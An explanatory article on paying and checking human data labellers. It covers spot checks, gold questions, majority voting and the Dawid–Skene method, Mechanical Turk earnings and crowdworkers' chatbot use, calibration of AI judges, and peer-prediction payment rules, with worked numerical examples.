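# Incentives for the people who make the ground-truth labels that AI systems depend on

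## Who makes human labels and why care is hard to buy

In machine learning, a label is a human judgement attached to an item: "spam" on an email, a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, a grade on an essay, or a tick beside the better of two chatbot answers. The labels that developers treat as correct when they train or test a system are usually called ground truth, whether or not they are correct. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that the term is awkward, because nobody would need labels if the true answer were already known for every item. Someone has to look at each item and decide, which takes time, and the buyer usually receives only the answer.

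### What the labels are for

In the simplest case, developers train a classifier to reproduce human labels. For chatbots, people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and each choice is a preference label. Developers then train a reward model to predict these choices and use it to train the chatbot.

People also use labels to measure models. A benchmark is a set of questions with an answer key, or a set of outputs that people have graded, and a model's score is only as reliable as the key or the grades.

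The newest use of human labels is to check an AI judge, a language model that grades or labels in place of a person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users who disagree with them, used a Llama model to label the full set of responses and had an expert label 320 of them to check it. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), which concerns a system that turns questions into database queries, two of the authors re-examined 234 cases, most of which the AI judge had flagged as faulty, and found that 148 of the 234 (63%) were false alarms. They had deliberately chosen a sample with many disputable cases, so 63% is not the judge's overall error rate.

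One might expect human labels to matter less once an AI judge produces most of them. The arithmetic of correcting a judge suggests the opposite. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, this judge accepts 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. Anyone who knows the 90% and the 70% can work back to the truth:

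true accuracy = (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50

But estimating those two rates, the 90% and the 70%, requires items that a person has also labelled. A million more AI judgements would make only the 60% more precise. With 200 human labels, half on correct answers and half on wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either side, however many items the AI judge labels. Using the same 200 labels to grade the model directly gives a margin of about seven points.

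The example is not unusual. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The judge would have saved human labels, compared with direct grading, in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on a companion test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its verdicts on GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the questions right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about 81%. Using Claude Sonnet 5 there would have taken four times as many human labels as doing without it. AI judges are more useful on easier tasks. On one of these, AlpacaEval, Lee and colleagues found that even a small model's verdicts gave tighter estimates than human labels alone. Still, *The RAT* (2026), on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents,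 reports that adding up to 5,000 AI verdicts to 200 human-labelled samples was no substitute for a modest amount of further human work.

These comparisons mostly assume the human labels are correct. Choi and colleagues used the test's answer key instead of human labels, and Lee and colleagues assume that human labelers agree. Suppose the people who checked the judge above were wrong on one item in ten, at random, in a set split evenly between correct and wrong answers. The judge's measured rates would fall from 90% and 70% to 84% and 64%, and a model that is right 80% of the time would get a corrected score of 87.5%. A little carelessness in a couple of hundred labels can therefore shift a score based on any number of AI verdicts, and collecting more verdicts will not reveal the error.

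### Who does the labelling

Crowdworkers on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk are paid per item. Contractors who compare chatbot answers typically earn an hourly wage, and doctors, lawyers and programmers do similar work at professional rates. Academics have written exam questions for AI models for prizes and a share of the credit. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website that shows two anonymous chatbots' answers side by side, vote on the answers and get only the use of the chatbots in return. The volunteers who rate fact-checks on Community Notes, the system on the social network X, gain at most some standing within it. Researchers also label a lot of data themselves, as in the database study, and can publish a paper as a result.

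### The price of care

In all these arrangements, the buyer cannot see how much effort the labeller makes. Economists describe this with a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work whose quality depends on something only the agent observes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) applies this model to preference labels and calls the problem moral hazard, because labellers who cut corners do not bear the full consequences. The company also cannot judge a labeller by how well the chatbot performs. Training mixes data from many people and from AI, so a poor result cannot be traced to any one labeller (Liu, Cai and colleagues, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, 2025).

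A stripped-down version of the model is enough to see what care costs. Suppose a careful look at an item costs the labeller c and gives the right label with probability a. A careless answer costs nothing and is right with probability g. The buyer has someone trusted re-examine a random share r of the finished labels (a spot check) and pays a bonus B for each checked label that is right. A careful labeller then expects r × B × a − c per item, a careless one r × B × g, and care pays only if

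r × B × (a − g) ≥ c

This is a special case of a condition that Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown derived in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) for students who grade one another's work while teaching assistants re-mark a few pieces. Careful and careless workers receive the same flat payment, so it doesn't affect the condition. Raising the flat rate may attract better people, but in this model it gives nobody a reason to look harder.

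If care takes 30 seconds and the labeller's time is worth $12 an hour, c is $0.10. Suppose also that careful labellers are right 95% of the time and guessers 50%, and that the buyer checks 5% of items. The bonus must then be at least 0.10 / (0.05 × 0.45), or about $4.44, which is 44 times the cost of the effort. The buyer rarely pays it, so the average payout per item is much lower, at about 21 cents for a careful labeller and 11 cents for a guesser.

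Checking twice as often halves the bonus needed, but trusted checkers are expensive, so buyers can instead check rarely and raise the stakes. B can also be a penalty, such as refused pay or a closed account, and *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) notes that harsh enough punishment can sustain effort even when the buyer checks only a small fraction of tasks. But careful people are wrong too, on one checked item in twenty in this example, and they would receive the same penalty. The inequality also assumes that labellers are indifferent to risk. Liu and colleagues assume, more realistically, that people dislike gambling with their wages, in which case a rare large bonus has to be even larger.

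The biggest problem is g, the accuracy a worker can reach without effort. If nine items in ten have the same answer, someone who always gives that answer is right 90% of the time without reading anything. The accuracy gap between careful and careless workers shrinks to five percentage points, and the required bonus jumps to $40. Showing workers an accurate AI suggestion has much the same effect. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that pay based only on accuracy must then grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

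For unpaid voters B is zero, so the inequality fails whenever care takes any effort. Some presumably read both answers anyway, out of curiosity or conscience. The model leaves out these motives, so it does not imply that everyone shirks. The ten researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed about their labelling projects tended to describe errors as good-faith mistakes, caused by tiredness or by shortcuts such as scanning for keywords. But all ten held research roles, so their accounts may not apply to strangers paid by the piece.

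### When few take care

Buyers often ask several people about the same item and keep the majority answer. *Crowd Labeling* (2013), a survey of such methods, gives the standard calculation of the chance that more than half of an odd number of labellers are right, given how often each one is right. In an example with five people and a yes/no question, careful people are right 90% of the time and the rest guess at random. If each person has a 50% chance of being careful, a single vote is right 70% of the time. If that chance is only 20%, a single vote is right 58% of the time.

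The accuracy of a majority vote depends heavily on whether people's errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. The left half of the table shows independent errors, where each careless person picks an answer by tossing their own coin. The right half shows shared errors, where careless people all follow the same cue, which is right half the time.

| Share who take care | Separate guesses: majority is right | Separate guesses: two people agree | Shared cue: majority is right | Shared cue: two people agree |
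|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 82% | 99% | 82% |
| Half | 84% | 58% | 70% | 71% |
| One in five | 65% | 51% | 52% | 83% |

Even when people's errors are independent, a majority vote is a poor substitute for care. One careful person is right 90% of the time, while the majority vote of five people from a pool in which half are careful is right 84% of the time. It takes nine people from that pool to match the one careful person.

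The shared cue is worse because a buyer who watched only the agreement rate would not see the problem. With one careful labeller in five, the majority label is barely better than a coin toss, yet any two labellers agree slightly more often than they would if everyone were careful. Such cues are easy to find. Gao and colleagues give the example of essays, where length and grammatical errors are visible at a glance but need not reflect quality. For chatbot answers, *Spot Check Equivalence* suggests that labellers without proper incentives may not make the effort to tell a truthful answer from one that merely sounds authoritative. A reward model trained on such labels would learn to favour the authoritative tone.

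Labelling teams still rely most often on agreement between labellers, partly because they can measure it without knowing the correct answers. Several of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but pursued it anyway because outsiders expect to see it.

### Effort, skill and disputed questions

Labels can be bad because labellers make too little effort, lack the skill, or face a question with no single right answer. The inequality helps explain why pay works so differently in each case.

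When the problem is lack of effort, a is well above g and the labeller has settled for g. Bonuses and checks can change that. When the problem is lack of skill, a is hardly above g however long the person looks. Someone with no medical training can stare at a scan for an hour and still be guessing, so the remedy is training or a different person. When the question is open to dispute, "right" just means matching whoever wrote the answer key. If careful people match the key on 60% of such items and careless people on 50%, the bonus in the example rises to $20, and it pays for practice at guessing the key-writer's opinions.

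Harvey and colleagues use finer categories for labelling problems. Error means that the labeller did not follow the instructions, which can come from poor effort or poor skill. Ambiguity means that the instructions do not settle the answer, impossibility means that the item holds too little information, and subjectivity means that the answer depends on personal values or beliefs. Identity problems arise when the label comes from the wrong kind of labeller, such as an AI supplying what were meant to be human preferences. The distinctions matter because better instructions can fix ambiguity but cannot supply information missing from a blurred photograph.

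Disputed questions seem to be a large part of the problem with preference labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that people disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and that pure labelling error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements. Experts disagree too. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, two experts who applied the same written rules to 100 responses reached a kappa of only 0.54 on one of the categories (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect). The AI judge's agreement with the first expert was almost as high, at 0.52, so the disagreement is probably not the fault of the judge or of careless experts.

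Using more labellers per item can at least reveal such disputes. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, simulated different ways to spend a labelling budget, using real data on subjective matters such as toxic comments. They found that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten labels per item, while most researchers collect one to five. If the aim is only to match the majority view, they found that labelling more items was generally a better use of the money.

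The causes of disagreement are hard to tell apart, since a tired labeller and a contested question can both produce it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) shows that the main source of error can depend on the standard used to measure it. Error came mainly from ambiguous items when measured against a shared consensus label, but mainly from stable differences between people when measured against labellers' own assessments of their answers. A more direct test is to give the same person the same item again some weeks later. Someone who was guessing will often change the answer, while someone with a settled opinion should mostly repeat it. Few researchers do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of more than 80,000 papers in computational linguistics, of which 56 reported such a check.

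Labellers can suffer when managers misjudge why they disagree. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who took widespread disagreement for carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of people. If ambiguous instructions caused the disagreement, replacement labellers will disagree just as much.

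## Mechanical Turk: repeated labels, gold questions and workers who use chatbots

Buyers, called requesters, could easily refuse to pay for work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the online marketplace that supplied labels for much of the machine-learning research of the 2010s. Amazon launched it in 2005, and it connected requesters with more than 500,000 workers, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk*. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes the process. A requester posted a small task with a price, and any eligible worker could take it. The requester then approved or rejected the result. Rejected work earned nothing and lowered the worker's approval rating, which was the share of their past work that requesters had accepted. Requesters usually knew workers only by an account number, so many used the rating to decide who could take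 their tasks.

Most tasks paid a few cents, according to FlowingData. At three cents each, a worker who spends ten seconds on a task makes $10.80 an hour, and one who spends thirty seconds makes $3.60. Most workers earned less than either amount. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined logs of 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers and found median earnings of about $2 an hour. That figure includes the unpaid time workers spent looking for tasks and doing work that requesters rejected or that they never submitted. Only 4% of workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage.

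### Several votes on each image

The best-known product of this workforce is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. In 2009, Deng, Dong and colleagues described how they ran image searches for thousands of categories and showed the results, many of them irrelevant, to Mechanical Turk workers with a definition of the category. The workers only had to say whether each picture contained the object.

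Several workers voted on each picture. Some categories needed more votes than others, because people agree more easily on whether a picture shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat. Deng and colleagues therefore collected at least ten votes per picture on a small sample from each category, and used them to work out how reliable a given pattern of votes was in that category. For the remaining pictures, they bought votes only until they reached a set level of confidence. When they checked 80 categories, an average of 99.7% of the pictures they had kept were correct. That figure doesn't count correct pictures that the voters rejected.

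The method worked partly because the question was easy and workers mostly made different mistakes. A majority vote corrects far fewer errors when careless people follow the same cue, as the earlier calculation with five voters showed.

### Estimating each worker's error rate

A plain majority vote treats every worker as equally reliable. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and each person's error rates together. It was for a medical problem in which several clinicians had assessed the same patients and nobody knew the true answers. The method starts with a rough guess at the answers and uses it to estimate each person's error rates. It then uses those error rates to weight people's votes and get better estimates of the answers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

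Take three workers, Ann, Ben and Cal, who each mark the same ten emails as spam or not spam. They all agree on two emails. Ben is the odd one out on four, Cal on three and Ann on one. Assume that spam and ordinary email are equally common and that each worker is equally accurate on both. (The full method drops these assumptions and estimates a separate error rate for each type of item.)

Start by treating the majority answer as the truth. Ann matches it on nine emails out of ten, Ben on six and Cal on seven, which gives provisional accuracies of 90%, 60% and 70%. Now go back to the email that Ann alone called spam. If it is spam, Ann is right and the other two are wrong, so the odds that it is spam are

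(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 2.57 to 1

or a probability of 72%. Ann's vote now outweighs the other two. The same calculation for all ten emails gives this:

| Emails | How the votes fell | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All three agree | 97% |
| 4 | Ben disagrees | 93% |
| 3 | Cal disagrees | 85% |
| 1 | Ann disagrees | 28% |

The next step is to score the workers again, using these probabilities instead of the simple majority. On the last email, for example, Ann gets 0.72 of a point and the others get 0.28 each. Ann's accuracy is now 89%, Cal's is 64% and Ben's is 50%, no better than guessing. With these new accuracies, the chance that the last email is spam rises from 72% to 83%.

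Ten emails are far too few to rely on, and nothing outside the votes confirms that Ann is right. She gets more weight because she agrees with the others more often than they agree with each other. That is reasonable if workers make mistakes independently, as the Dawid–Skene method assumes.

### Gold questions

A buyer who doesn't want to rely on agreement between workers can mix in items with known answers. Labelling systems use these gold questions to screen workers, weight their labels and trigger bonuses or penalties, according to Yin and colleagues, who cite Ipeirotis and colleagues (2010) and Oleson and colleagues (2011).

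Suppose new workers are screened with ten yes/no gold questions and must get at least eight right. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, and a careful worker who is right on 90% of items passes 93% of the time. Raising the pass mark to nine would keep out nearly all the guessers but also turn away about a quarter of the careful workers. A longer test separates the two groups better but costs more.

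To weight workers' labels, the buyer can put each worker's score on the gold questions into the odds formula above. A worker who is right 90% of the time then counts for slightly more than five workers who are right 60% of the time.

Ipeirotis and colleagues pointed out that raw accuracy can be a misleading measure of a worker's quality. They had workers rate websites for adult content on a four-step scale. A strict worker who rates most sites one step too high has low accuracy, but the buyer can correct the labels by moving them down a step. If most sites are clean, a worker who calls every site clean may have high accuracy, but the labels are worthless. The researchers therefore scored workers by how much uncertainty remained after correcting for their habits.

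Gold questions play the same role in setting pay as the spot checks in the first section, and they are cheaper because nobody has to re-examine the work. In that section's example, making one item in five a gold question would cut the necessary bonus from $4.44 to $1.11. The average payout would stay the same, but a fifth of the paid work would produce no new labels.

Gold questions work only if workers can't tell which ones they are. On a big job, workers see the same few gold questions repeatedly, so they can answer those carefully and rush the rest. Oleson and colleagues, who worked on the labelling platform CrowdFlower, used software to generate new gold questions by inserting typical mistakes into correct items. Workers who got one wrong were shown an explanation, so the questions also served as training.

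### What higher pay and bonuses changed

In the classic experiment on pay levels, Mason and Watts (2009) asked Mechanical Turk workers to put sets of traffic-camera pictures in chronological order for nothing, 1 cent, 5 cents or 10 cents a set. Workers who earned more completed more sets but did not order them more accurately. Afterwards, workers said the work was worth more than they had received, and the better-paid named higher sums. Mason and Watts concluded that workers had judged the work's value by their own pay, so the better-paid felt no more motivated than the rest. In a second experiment, with word puzzles, workers paid for each finished puzzle did better work for less money than those paid for each word they found.

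This fits the simple model in the first section, where a higher flat rate gives workers no reason to look harder. Ho and colleagues got a different result. They paid 1,000 workers a base rate of $0.50 to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted spelling mistakes. After accepting the task, one group heard nothing about a bonus, a second learned that everyone would get an extra dollar, and a third learned that they would get the dollar if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Both the unconditional and the conditional dollar led workers to find an average of 1.3 more mistakes than those who heard nothing about a bonus.

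Another part of the experiment suggests why. Ho and colleagues told half of the workers in each group that they would get the base payment as long as they found at least one mistake, and the first mistake was always near the top of the page. Workers with this guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it when nobody got a bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got the extra dollar. Workers without the guarantee seem to have worked harder because they feared rejection. If so, the "flat" payment on Mechanical Turk worked like the bonus B in the inequality, since workers could lose it by doing badly, and a higher payment meant more to lose. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers in the earlier studies either had easy tasks or already knew from the instructions what counted as good enough, so there was less room for higher pay to improve their work.

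The conditional bonus still has an advantage, because the buyer pays it only to people who reach the target, but it has to be big enough to notice. Ho and colleagues found that small bonuses did little, which helps explain disappointing results in some earlier studies. In one study they cite, by Shaw and colleagues, the bonus was 3 cents on top of 30. In another, *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013), bonuses of 4 to 32 cents on a base of 1 cent all produced work of about the same quality. Perhaps even 4 cents was enough to get people's full effort, but the experiment couldn't test this because it had no group without a bonus. Workers did try harder when the bonus rose from one task to the next, and less hard when it fell, so a buyer who starts with generous bonuses may find them awkward to cut.

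Ho and colleagues also compared four tasks and found that bonuses improved quality only where people who spent longer did better work. This benefit from spending longer corresponds to the gap between a, the accuracy of careful workers, and g, the accuracy of careless ones. A requester can check for this gap cheaply by running a small batch at ordinary pay and seeing whether the slower workers are more accurate. If they aren't, a bonus will mostly reward people who were already good at the task.

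### How many workers use chatbots

In the summer of 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an old Mechanical Turk task to see how many workers were using chatbots (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper into about 100 words, a task they expected to take around four minutes. After removing duplicates, they had 46 summaries from 44 workers.

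General-purpose detectors of AI text did poorly on this material, so Veselovsky and colleagues trained their own. They used human-written text from the original version of the task, which predated ChatGPT, and 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote from the same abstracts. The detector was right 99% of the time on examples it had not seen. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as more likely AI-written than not, and it gave 15 (33%) at least a 98% probability of being AI-written. The often-quoted estimate that 33–46% of workers used AI comes from these two figures.

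The researchers also recorded what each worker typed and pasted, which the detector did not use. The detector classed all five entirely typed summaries as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it classed ten as AI-written. So the detector was probably fairly accurate. But the sample is very small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two estimates together span 20% to 61%. Summarising is also close to a worst case, because it is slow for people and quick with a chatbot. Workers would gain much less from using one to label whether a picture shows a cat.

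A larger follow-up on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers, gave similar numbers. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI for the same task. In a second round with 720 workers, the estimate was 28% among those who got no instructions about AI, and 16% among those whom the researchers asked directly not to use it and who saw the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. The direct request had a drawback, because among summaries that the detector classed as human, those from workers who received it kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. Workers' own reports of AI use were also unreliable. Of 31 workers whom the strictest checks identified as AI users, 11 admitted it when asked.

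Later studies disagree widely about how many workers use chatbots, and much of the disagreement is explained by the choice of platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). Their checks, which combined copying and pasting with workers' own admissions, flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Two in five of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of the 49 may not have been separate people. All the Mechanical Turk participants had approval ratings above 98%, so those ratings seem to be a poor guide to quality, probably because requesters had been approving such work for years. The flagged participants did not finish faster than the others, so discarding the quickest responses would not have helped.

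Some researchers worry more about software that completes whole surveys without a person. For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected automated respondents at rates of 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% elsewhere, and most of these looked like old-fashioned survey bots. Differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than automated responses did. Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could pass survey checks, objects that outsiders cannot verify the result because they cannot test the detector. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across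 online survey platforms* (2026) used different tests on seven platforms and found failure rates from 6% to 41%, against 2.4% for people tested in person. Failing such a test doesn't prove that an AI agent answered, but with results this far apart, it is still unclear how common AI agents are.

The best evidence on workers' use of chatbots comes from October 2026. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured it from chat histories rather than inferring it from the submitted text. The study recruited 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their chat histories, and matched these with records of 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. An AI model then classified the chats that took place during a task, and its classifications agreed fairly well with human ones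 on a sample of 100. Although 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on a task at least once, they had done so in only 1% of their submissions, with no detectable rise over time.

That is much lower than a third, but the two results are compatible. Most work on Prolific is less suited to a chatbot than summarising a medical abstract. The 1% is also likely to miss some use, since three-quarters of the workers regularly used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not have. People who hand over their chat histories may also be more honest than average. But the study included only frequent ChatGPT users, which should push the figure up. The result can't be extended to Mechanical Turk, where every comparison found far worse data.

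Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, so a buyer who hires several of them could have a serious problem even on a platform where AI use is rare. About half of the assisted submissions included answers such as choices and ratings, the usual form of a label, but Prolific's detector for AI-written answers covers only open-ended text.

Workers also risked little by using chatbots. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. In 60 cases the chats showed that the instructions banned AI, and the researchers paid in every case. Fear of rejection seems to have kept Ho and colleagues' proofreaders working, but it can hardly have much effect when rejection is this rare.

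### Why copied answers defeat repeated labels

AI-assisted labels can still be good. In the Prolific follow-up, summaries that the detector classed as AI-written kept 40% of the abstract's key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones. This benefited requesters who wanted a good summary, although asking a chatbot directly would have been cheaper. AI use becomes a problem when a requester buys several labels for the same item and treats them as separate opinions.

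Suppose a model labels 85% of items correctly, and three workers all submit its answer. The majority is right 85% of the time, the same as a single label. A buyer who believes that the three worked independently would calculate

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

and expect 94%. The error is worse for items on which all three agree. With independent workers, a unanimous label would be right 99.5% of the time, because three people would rarely make the same mistake at once. Here every label is unanimous and 15% of them are wrong. The buyer expects one mistake in about 180 unanimous labels and gets one in seven. Buying five labels would raise the expected accuracy to 97% and leave the real accuracy at 85%.

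The Dawid–Skene method can make this worse. If two of the three workers copy the model and the third works carefully and is right 95% of the time, the two copiers always agree, so they form the majority and get a perfect score in the first round. The careful worker agrees with them only when she and the model are both right or both wrong, which happens about 82% of the time on yes/no items. The method therefore rates her the worst of the three although she is the most accurate, and each later round starts from that mistake.

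Real cases should be less extreme, because workers use different chatbots, the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and some people edit what they get. But AI-assisted answers still seem to resemble one another. In the Prolific follow-up, the summaries classed as AI-written scored 46% on a measure of sameness, against 27% for the human ones. Xu and Malkin also found that the answers they flagged were closer to each other in meaning than the rest. Both results concern written text, and similar wording need not mean identical mistakes, so they are only indirect evidence about labels such as "spam" or "not spam".

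The damage this does depends on how many workers copy. If each worker uses the same model on a third of items, chosen at random, at least two of the three labels come from the model on 26% of items. If they use it on 84% of items, as the Mechanical Turk survey might suggest, the figure is 93%. If they use it on 1%, the figure is about three items in 10,000, which hardly matters. But that low figure assumes that AI use is spread evenly, and Sehgal and colleagues found that it isn't.

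Gold questions still measure accuracy fairly when workers use chatbots, but a worker's score doesn't show who else makes the same mistakes. A worker who copies a model that is right 85% of the time will score about 85% and will pass the earlier ten-question test 82% of the time. To find shared mistakes, the buyer can compare which gold questions each pair of workers got wrong. On 40 gold questions, two independent workers who are each right 85% of the time should have about one miss in common, while two who copy the same model will have about six. Honest workers also tend to miss the same hard questions, so a high overlap is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove copying. Some researchers instead try to score such data by comparing workers with one another, an approach described in the next section.

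The problem is most serious when people label data to check an AI judge. If the workers copy their answers from the same model, the judge will appear to make no mistakes, whatever its true accuracy. If they copy from a different model that shares some of the judge's errors, those shared errors will go undetected. Extra pay may not prevent this. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI use was, if anything, more common on tasks that paid more, although chatbots may simply have been more useful for those tasks.

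### The closure of Mechanical Turk

Amazon shut Mechanical Turk for good on 30 September 2026, having stopped accepting new customers on 30 July, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"*. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that Amazon gave no specific reason, so blaming chatbots, whether for spoiling the data or for taking over the work, would be a guess. Amazon also removed the Mechanical Turk workforce from SageMaker Ground Truth, its service for labelling AI training data. Requesters have until 30 October to approve or reject the last tasks, and Amazon will automatically approve any they leave undecided, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

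## Paying labellers for agreeing with one another

Gold questions and spot checks need somebody who already has trustworthy answers. Where nobody does, a buyer can compare labellers' answers with one another and pay them according to the result. These payment rules, called peer prediction, are meant to make careful, honest work the best-paid option even though the buyer never learns the right answer to any item.

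The simplest rule pays two people whenever they give the same answer. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) calls this output agreement and gives the example of the ESP game, in which two strangers online saw the same picture and scored when they typed the same word.

Suppose labellers mark comments as "fine" or "bad", and a careful labeller is right 90% of the time on either kind. Two careful labellers agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of comments. Two people who mark everything "fine" without reading agree on 100%, so they earn more than the careful pair if pay depends on agreement.

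Payment for agreement can also lead labellers to misreport their judgement of comments they have read carefully. If only one comment in a hundred is bad, most "bad" marks are false alarms. A labeller who thinks a comment is bad should therefore expect an honest partner to call it "fine" five times in six. She earns more by marking it "fine" too, even though the buyer wants to find the rare bad comments.

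### The first two repairs

*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) credits Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) with the first rule that makes honesty an equilibrium without checking answers. Honesty is an equilibrium when no labeller can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. Their rule treats each label as a forecast of what another labeller will say and pays for the forecast's accuracy.

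Take the example with one bad comment in ten, and suppose the buyer knows all the figures. If a labeller says "bad", the buyer works out a 50% chance that her partner will say "bad" too. If she says "fine", the chance is 11%. One suitable payment is

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the partner says "bad" and 0 otherwise. A labeller who thinks a comment is bad expects 0.75 for saying so and 0.60 for saying "fine". One who thinks it is fine expects 0.90 for saying so and 0.75 for saying "bad". Honesty pays in both cases, as long as the partner is honest.

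However, if everyone always says "fine", each person scores 0.99 per comment, while careful and honest labellers average 0.87. So although honesty is an equilibrium under this rule, it isn't the best-paid one. The buyer also has to know in advance how often honest labellers agree, which is difficult when nobody has done the job yet.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the need for that knowledge by also asking each person to predict how everyone else will answer. An answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Honesty is then the best-paid equilibrium, but the proof needs an unlimited number of people per question, and a buyer of labels typically pays for three or five. A later version by Witkowski and Parkes (2012) works with small groups, but it pays the maximum to people who all give the same answer every time. Shnayder and colleagues also object that people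 are bad at reasoning about probabilities and that forms asking for predictions are cumbersome.

Both rules come from research on opinions people already hold, such as their views of a product they bought. A labeller has no opinion about a comment until she reads it, so the payment has to give her a reason to read it as well as to report her opinion honestly.

### Subtracting agreement on unrelated items

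*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) addresses the problem of effort by using the fact that each person labels many items. A labeller earns a point for agreeing with a partner on an item both have labelled. The buyer then subtracts the agreement he would expect anyway, which he estimates by comparing her answers on some items with the partner's answers on different ones. Neither labeller knows who the other is or how each item is used in the scoring.

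If two labellers always say "fine", they agree on every shared item and on every pair of unrelated items. Subtracting the second agreement rate from the first gives each a score of 1 − 1 = 0. Labellers who toss coins also score 0 on average, even if the coins are biased. Only labellers whose answers depend on the item agree more often on the same item than on different ones.

The table gives the score for two labellers who are each right 90% of the time. The last column shows how much the buyer must pay per point to cover 10 cents of effort per item, the figure used in the first section.

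| Share of items that are bad | Agreement on the same item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average score for care | Pay needed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 82% | 50% | 0.32 | $0.31 |
| One in ten | 82% | 70.5% | 0.115 | $0.87 |
| One in a hundred | 82% | 80.7% | 0.013 | $7.89 |

In general, if labellers are right with probability p and a share b of items is bad, the average score is

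2 × (2p − 1)² × b × (1 − b)

(The formula printed in the paper leaves out the 2, but the paper's own definition of the score gives the figures in the table.)

The labellers in the last row work as hard and as accurately as those in the first, but their score is one twenty-fifth as large. When nearly every item is fine, two labellers agree mostly for that reason, whether or not they are careful. The reward for care therefore shrinks as bad items become rarer, which is a problem because people often label data to find something rare. Pay based on accuracy has the same weakness (see the first section).

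Raising the price per point keeps the average bonus at 10 cents but makes each item riskier for the labeller. A labeller can score minus one on an item, and few people would take a job in which they might owe the buyer $7.89. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every score so that nobody goes below zero. In the last row, this raises the average payment to about $8 for an item that takes 10 cents of effort.

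Gains and losses largely cancel out over a long job, so a smaller cushion would be enough, but the job would have to be very long. A careful labeller's average is two standard errors above zero after about 50 shared items if one item in ten is bad, but only after about 1,300 if one in a hundred is bad.

### Questions with more than two answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's proof covers only yes/no questions, and their score can reward misreporting when some answers are close together. Suppose people grade essays from one to five. If one grader gives an essay a one, another is more likely to give it a one or a two. Two graders can then raise their scores by both reporting "one" whenever they think the grade is one or two. This works because they gain more matches on shared essays than on unrelated ones, but it leaves the buyer unable to tell the two grades apart.

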